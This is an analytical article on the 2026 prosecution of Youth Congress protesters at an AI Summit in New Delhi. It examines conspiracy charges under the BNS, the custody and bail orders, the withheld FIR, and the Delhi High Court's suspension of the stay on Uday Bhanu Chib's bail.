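The police are almost certainly right that the Youth Congress planned the protest. Ten men came to the exhibition with matching T-shirts under their jackets, and Chib said the same afternoon that "we held this protest today". But nearly every protest involves meetings, printing and choosing a venue. Under section 61 of the BNS, an agreement is a criminal conspiracy only if the parties agree to do something illegal or to use illegal means, so the prosecution has to show what illegal act or means the 18 accused agreed on.

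Parliament added the words "common object" to the older definition of conspiracy, and according to the commentary in the Bureau's handbook, prosecutors must now establish "more than mere agreement". Courts do not have to follow the commentary, but it is awkward for Delhi Police because the Bureau and the police both answer to the Home Ministry.

Prosecutors could more easily win a minor conspiracy conviction, because the code defines "illegal" broadly enough to include anything that gives grounds for a civil lawsuit. Using a visitor's pass to disrupt an exhibition might qualify, as might a plan to obstruct officials or ignore a prohibitory order. Prosecutors would not need to prove violence in these cases, but the maximum sentence for this kind of conspiracy is six months. For a longer sentence, they would have to prove an agreement to commit a more serious offence, such as assaulting police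 officers.

Nothing reported from the chargesheet points to such an agreement. The alleged planning was about how to enter the summit and attract attention. If a protester did injure an officer, that could justify a charge against him, but it would not show that he and the others had met in a restaurant weeks earlier and agreed to do it.

Prosecutors have a better argument against the men in the hall under Section 190, because it covers offences that members of an unlawful assembly knew were likely. Anyone who protests inside a heavily guarded building can expect a struggle with the guards, but a protester who expects the guards to drag him out may not expect his companions to hit them.

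Section 190 also does not cover people who were not part of the assembly. The police case diary recorded that Chib was not at the scene, according to ANI (2026). The court said that absence does not exonerate a person, which is correct, since a conspirator can be guilty without being present. But because he was absent, the case against Chib depends heavily on what he agreed to, and approving a peaceful protest is different from approving an assault.

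For the speech charges, by contrast, the agreement is easy to prove, because somebody had to decide on the slogans before printing them. It is harder to show that the slogans broke section 196 or 197. If they did, the conspiracy charge would follow almost automatically and carry up to three years in prison.

The published lists of charges do not include criminal trespass, which covers entering someone's property in order to commit an offence or annoy the person in possession. It seems a more natural charge than promoting enmity for men who came in as ordinary visitors. It carries only three months in prison, so the case would also have been much less serious.

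The police emphasize the move from Jantar Mantar to the summit, but this shows only that the accused wanted a bigger audience. Pawan Khera openly defended that choice on the day of the protest, and none of the twelve provisions makes it a crime to want foreign delegates to see a demonstration. Messages telling the men to fight the guards or resist removal would be far more damaging, and the prosecution may have some among its 5,000 pages. Without such messages, the most serious conspiracy that the public evidence supports is one to disrupt an exhibition, which carries a maximum of six months in prison.

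## The court rulings on custody and bail

In February and March 2026, magistrates and judges at the Patiala House court complex in New Delhi ruled on whether the police needed to hold the accused while they investigated. For the first week, they mostly agreed that the police did. On 28 February, a magistrate granted Chib bail, a judge suspended it the same day, and the dispute went to the Delhi High Court. No court has yet ruled on whether the protest was a criminal conspiracy.

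### The first custody orders

The police brought the four men from the summit before Judicial Magistrate Ravi on 21 February and asked for five days of police custody. According to News Arena's *Cong protest at AI Summit* (2026), the police said the men had raised anti-national slogans and displayed "objectionable" images of Modi. They also wanted to recover the men's phones, trace the funding and find out who had printed the T-shirts, and argued that this required custody because the men came from different states.

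The defence lawyer replied that the men had exercised a democratic right and that there was no evidence of an anti-national speech. He argued that if protesting justified arrest, the police should also arrest members of parliament who protest inside parliament. The Tribune's *4 Youth Congress workers sent to 5-day police custody* also quotes the defence as saying that the men's "simple demand was for employment".

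Ravi granted all five days of custody and rejected the four men's bail applications, Scroll reported. The practical grounds for custody were better than those based on the slogans, because police can plausibly learn about phones and printers by questioning a suspect. The slogans were already on video, and questioning the men would not change what the slogans meant.

Three days later the police asked Ravi for seven days' custody of Chib. The prosecutor, Atul Shrivastav, argued that raising such slogans at an international event threatened India's sovereignty, and that the violence that followed amounted to rioting. Chib's lawyers said that he had not been at the event, had no direct role and knew nothing about the T-shirts, and that the search for more T-shirts was too trivial to justify custody.

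Ravi gave the police four days of custody. ANI quotes him as writing that the "mere incantation" of phrases about sovereignty could not justify prolonged custody, and that the police had to show a "rational nexus" between the questioning they wanted and a specific need of the investigation. He thought they had done so, because at least one alleged conspirator was missing and the police had not finished following the digital and financial trails. Chib had not been in the hall, and Ravi addressed this partly by relying on a statement by Krishna Hari, one of the four men from the summit. The police alleged that Chib had conceived the protest and directed it remotely, and that Hari had kept him informed, including when Hari entered Bharat Mandapam.

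Hari's statement was more useful to the police at this hearing than it is likely to be at a trial. Indian evidence law generally bars prosecutors from using a confession to police against the accused, because of the risk of coercion. To prove the same thing at trial, they would need messages, call records or a witness.

Chib's lawyer Rupesh Singh Bhadoria told Pritam that police custody was unlawful for offences punishable by less than seven years, and that the police were "making a mockery of the law". He overstated the rule, because the code does not rule out police custody for these offences. A magistrate should check the police's reasons for the arrest before authorising detention.

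On 25 February Chief Judicial Magistrate Mridul Gupta extended the custody of the original four and of Jitendra Yadav, whom police had arrested in Gwalior, by four days. The police had asked for five days. They said they had seized several phones and found that the accused had been in touch with one another, but still had to match call records and locations and go through WhatsApp and Telegram groups, NewsDrum reported. They also wanted to confront the five men with Chib and with Bhudev Sharma, whom they called another "key" conspirator. The defence said there were "no coherent reasons" for more custody. The next day Gupta granted the police three days' custody of the three men they had brought from Himachal Pradesh, according to News Arena India.

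The extension brought the first four men's police custody to nine days, out of a possible 15. Some of the reasons for it were weak. The police had work to do on the phones, but they could have done most of it without keeping the owners in custody.

### The FIR that the police withheld

On 24 February Ravi also heard a complaint that the police had not given the accused a copy of the FIR. Chib argued in his application that this damaged his constitutional right to defend himself.

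The investigating officer answered that a deputy commissioner of police had marked the FIR as "sensitive". NewsDrum reported that the officer relied on a Supreme Court judgment that requires police to post FIRs on their websites within 24 hours, except in sensitive cases such as sexual offences, insurgency and terrorism.

Ravi held that a court had to look at the alleged offence, and that the police could not settle the matter by applying a label. The alleged offence arose from a "symbolic protest" without the "hallmarks of terrorism/insurgency", he wrote in the order, which ThePrint saw. He found that withholding the FIR breached section 230 of the BNSS and two articles of the constitution, which guarantee fair procedure and a prompt explanation of the grounds of arrest. He also saw no risk to the investigation, especially now that the Crime Branch had taken it over.

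The Supreme Court judgment gave the police little support because it was about publishing FIRs, and Chib only wanted his own copy. A good reason to keep an FIR off a website may not justify withholding it from the accused. Ravi's use of section 230 is more open to question because the section applies to cases "instituted on a police report", which normally means after the chargesheet, and the police had not filed one yet. His constitutional grounds did not have this problem.

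The order's significance is limited. Ravi rejected a comparison with terrorism, but that comparison was easy to reject, and he sent Chib into police custody the same day.

### Chib's bail and the stay

On 27 February, Additional Sessions Judge Prashant Sharma granted interim anticipatory bail to Nigam Bhandari, the Youth Congress general secretary, which meant that the police would have to release him on bail if they arrested him. His lawyer denied that Bhandari had been at the venue and told the court that he had undergone jaw surgery, had no criminal record, would cooperate and had never been served with a police notice. The police wanted to question him in custody because the investigation was at an early stage. Sharma set bonds of 25,000 rupees and made the protection last until 24 March so that the court could collect enough material to decide, News Arena India reported.

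Chib's four days of custody ended that night. The police took him to the home of the duty magistrate, Vanshika Mehta, at about 1 am on 28 February. Bhadoria said the police had first told the defence to expect a hearing at 6 am, according to Asianet Newsable.

The police asked to hold Chib longer so they could trace two co-accused. Deccan Chronicle's *‘Bail Is Rule’ Order Stayed by Delhi Sessions Court* and The Tribune's *Court stays bail to Youth Congress chief Chib* report that they asked for three more days, while Bar and Bench and Deccan Herald report seven.

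Mehta refused further custody and granted bail at about 3.30 am. She wrote in a handwritten order that the investigating officer had given no cogent reason to extend it. LiveLaw's *AI Summit Protest* reported that Chib had joined the investigation after receiving a notice and that the police already had his phone. Mehta also found that he had strong roots in society and was not a flight risk. According to ThePrint, she wrote that nobody should lose their liberty "on mere conjectures" or mainly because the police had yet to arrest the co-accused.

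On 24 February, Ravi had treated a missing conspirator as a reason for custody, so Mehta was stricter with the police than Ravi had been. The difference is defensible because police had arrested Chib only that morning when he appeared before Ravi, but had had four days to ask him where the others were by the time he appeared before Mehta.

Mehta required a surety bond of 50,000 rupees and ordered Chib to surrender his passport and electronic devices. She kept him in judicial custody until Sunday morning so that officials could check his bail documents. He was still in custody when the police went to the sessions court later that Saturday.

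Additional Sessions Judge Amit Bansal stayed the bail that evening, without hearing Chib's lawyers, and listed the case for 6 March. Bar and Bench reported that Bansal called the case "rare and exceptional" and wrote that the situation demanded an ex parte order. Unless a higher court stepped in, Chib would spend at least six more days in custody before the sessions court heard his side.

### Bail for nine others

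On the evening of 1 March, Ravi granted bail to nine of the 14 people the police had arrested by then. They included the four men from the summit, Jitendra Yadav and two of the three men from the resort in Himachal Pradesh.

The prosecution argued that the protest had threatened national security and international relations by disrupting a high-profile event. It said the investigation was still under way and the accused might tamper with evidence. According to PTI, it also argued that the constitutional right to peaceful protest comes with conditions. The defence said the protest was non-violent and protected by the constitutional freedoms of speech and assembly. It also cited *Satender Kumar Antil*, a Supreme Court case with guidelines that make bail the norm for most offences punishable by up to seven years in prison.

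Ravi agreed that none of the alleged offences carried more than seven years. The police had argued that a court could make the sentences run one after another, which might make the total much longer. Ravi rejected this argument because a judge considering bail has to deal with the accused's present liberty, not "the mirage of potential conviction", as Bar and Bench quotes him. He was right to reject it, because police can nearly always list several offences for one event, and adding up the sentences would leave the seven-year threshold with little meaning. He also wrote that detention without an investigative need becomes punishment before conviction.

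He described the protest as "at highest" a "symbolic political critique", with slogans that did not incite anyone and had no communal or regional content. If a trial judge took the same view of the slogans, the charge of promoting enmity between groups, under section 196 of the BNS, would probably fail. His findings that nobody had defaced property and that the delegates had not panicked matter less for guilt, because none of the twelve provisions the police relied on requires defacement or panic.

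The order is weakest on the officers' injuries. "At highest" usually means that a judge is taking the prosecution's case at its strongest, which here was that the men had assaulted police. On 21 February Ravi had referred to "grievous injuries" and hospital records, but he did not mention them in the passages the press quoted from his order of 1 March. He may have decided that the injuries were minor or dealt with them elsewhere in the order, but his description of the protesters' exit as "orderly" is hard to assess without knowing which.

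The trial court does not have to follow any of these findings. At a bail hearing, the judge reads the police papers and listens to the lawyers, but no witness has testified or been cross-examined. The judge mainly considers whether the accused will come to court, leave the witnesses alone and let the police finish investigating. The judge can therefore grant bail to someone who is probably guilty or refuse it to someone who is innocent. At trial, the prosecution has to prove every element of each offence beyond reasonable doubt. When Mehta granted Chib bail, she wrote that guilt was "a matter of trial".

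The findings that helped the police were also provisional. Ravi wrote on 24 February that the police papers indicated, on a first view, that Chib had operated "from behind the scenes". Neither this finding nor his later description of the protest as symbolic was a verdict.

### The High Court's order of 2 March

Chib's lawyers challenged the stay in the Delhi High Court, where Justice Saurabh Banerjee heard them on Monday 2 March. They argued that the sessions court should not have taken up the police's petition, and that in any case Bansal had misapplied the Supreme Court's test for staying bail.

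The police had challenged Mehta's order with a revision petition under section 438 of the BNSS. In a revision, a higher court checks whether a lower court's order was legal and proper. The code bars revision of interlocutory orders, which are made during a case and do not end it. Otherwise, either side could delay a prosecution by contesting every adjournment and summons.

Sidharth Luthra, the senior lawyer representing Chib, argued that Mehta's order was interlocutory and that the police could not challenge it through a revision petition, according to Bar and Bench. He said the High Court's own rules allowed a magistrate to refuse police custody and grant bail at the same hearing. He also complained that the police had not given him a copy of their petition. D. P. Singh, one of the national government's senior law officers, replied for the police that Mehta's order was really a refusal of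 police custody, with bail only a consequence, and that such an order was not interlocutory.

Thapliyal (2026), in *No Application Of Mind*, reports that Luthra argued the reverse, that an order deciding bail on its merits is not interlocutory and therefore cannot be revised. This is probably a slip. The argument would make no sense, because the code bars revision only of interlocutory orders, and Deccan Herald (2026) reports Luthra's argument the same way as Bar and Bench.

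Luthra had the stronger position on precedent. In *Amar Nath versus State of Haryana* in 1977, the Supreme Court gave bail orders as an example of interlocutory orders, and in 2004 it said that an order granting police custody was also interlocutory. Singh's best answer would be that refusing custody is different from granting it. The police cannot ordinarily take someone on bail back into police custody, so Mehta's order nearly ended the matter for them. But the dispute was only about which procedure the police should have used. They could have applied to the High Court or a sessions court to cancel bail, which the BNSS separately allows.

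The test for staying bail comes from a money-laundering case that the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. The trial court had granted the accused, Parvinder Singh Khurana, bail in an order of more than 50 pages. Six days later the Delhi High Court stayed the order without hearing his lawyer, who was present. The case then came up on 28 dates, three judges withdrew from it, and the stay lasted almost a year.

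Justice Oka (2024), in *Parvinder Singh Khurana versus Directorate of Enforcement*, held that a court with the power to cancel bail can also stay a bail order, but only in exceptional cases. There must be a very strong case, on a first view, that grounds for cancelling the bail exist. Those grounds are limited to misconduct by the accused, such as breaking the bail conditions, and bail orders that are "wholly unjustified, patently illegal, or perverse". Oka gave the examples of a bail order without reasons and an accused who threatens witnesses. The court must also briefly record why the case is exceptional.

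The rule is even stricter for an ex parte stay. The judge must give specific reasons why the case is one of the rare ones that cannot wait for the accused to be heard, and must then immediately hear the accused on whether the stay should continue. Oka reasoned that a stay is seldom necessary because the police can take the accused back into custody if the prosecution later gets the bail cancelled, and the court can add conditions to prevent an escape in the meantime.

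Neither of Oka's examples resembles Chib's case. Mehta had given reasons, and Chib was still in custody, so he could not have misused his freedom. A hearing six days later was not immediate either. Although Oka had written almost exactly the opposite, the state's lawyers cited the Khurana judgment to argue that an ex parte stay did not need specific reasons, Deccan Herald reported.

Banerjee went through Bansal's order in court and asked the prosecution to show him where the reasoning was. "We are all humans," he said. "We have to see from the perspective of liberty." In his written order, he noted that Bansal had cited the Khurana judgment and called the case rare and very exceptional without explaining why. The state's lawyers wanted to file a reply before he decided. He agreed to hear them later but suspended the stay in the meantime, which restored Chib's bail.

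Banerjee's ruling was narrow. He faulted Bansal for not giving reasons, but left open whether the police could use a revision petition and whether Mehta had been right to grant bail. The state's lawyers did not persuade him that Bansal had good reasons and had failed to write them down. Banerjee told the parties that he would decide the petition itself after a hearing, according to Lokmat Times (2026).

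Reports differ on when the High Court was to hear the case again. Thapliyal gives 6 March and Deccan Herald gives 1 April. The April date is more likely, because 6 March was the date Bansal had set for the sessions court.

### The case since March

On 11 March Bansal granted interim protection from arrest to Umesh Chandra Padala, whom the police accused of designing the T-shirts and helping the alleged main conspirator (Bar and Bench, 2026). Bansal told Padala to cooperate with the investigation and told the Crime Branch to give him seven days' written notice before any arrest, which would give him time to return to court. Bansal had also stayed Chib's bail, so this fairly generous order suggests that the judge was not simply siding with the police throughout. The Statesman's *AI summit shirtless protest case* (2026), which dates the order to 10 March, reported that two other men, Manish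 Sharma and Rajeev Kumar, were also waiting for hearings on anticipatory bail.

In October, six months after the police filed their chargesheet, Chib asked for his passport back. His lawyer argued that he had cooperated, that the original bail order had described him as no flight risk, and that keeping the passport served no purpose after the chargesheet. Prashant Prakash, the special public prosecutor, replied that the court had imposed the condition to make sure Chib turned up. He added that Chib had not mentioned any hardship or travel plans and was wasting the court's time.

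Additional Sessions Judge Dhirendra Rana refused on 24 October to delete the bail condition requiring Chib to deposit his passport. He held that a chargesheet was not enough reason to delete a bail condition and that depositing a passport was not "an onerous task by any stretch of imagination", webindia123 reported. To go abroad, Chib must first get permission from the trial court. He can then ask for the passport for a fixed period and must promise to return it.

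The prosecution had the stronger argument here, because the need to bring an accused person to court lasts until the end of the trial. Still, the condition requires the president of a national political organisation to ask a court for permission before every foreign trip, in a case where the maximum sentence for any single offence is five years. Rana might have weighed the request differently if Chib had named a specific trip.

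Chib's bail was still in force at that point, eight months after Bansal had stayed it. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of how the High Court petition had ended. The chargesheet may have removed most of the reason for the petition, since the police had by then finished the investigation they wanted custody for, but this is a guess.

There were also no reports that a court had framed charges. When deciding whether to frame charges, a judge can discharge an accused person, or drop individual offences and let the case go ahead on the rest.
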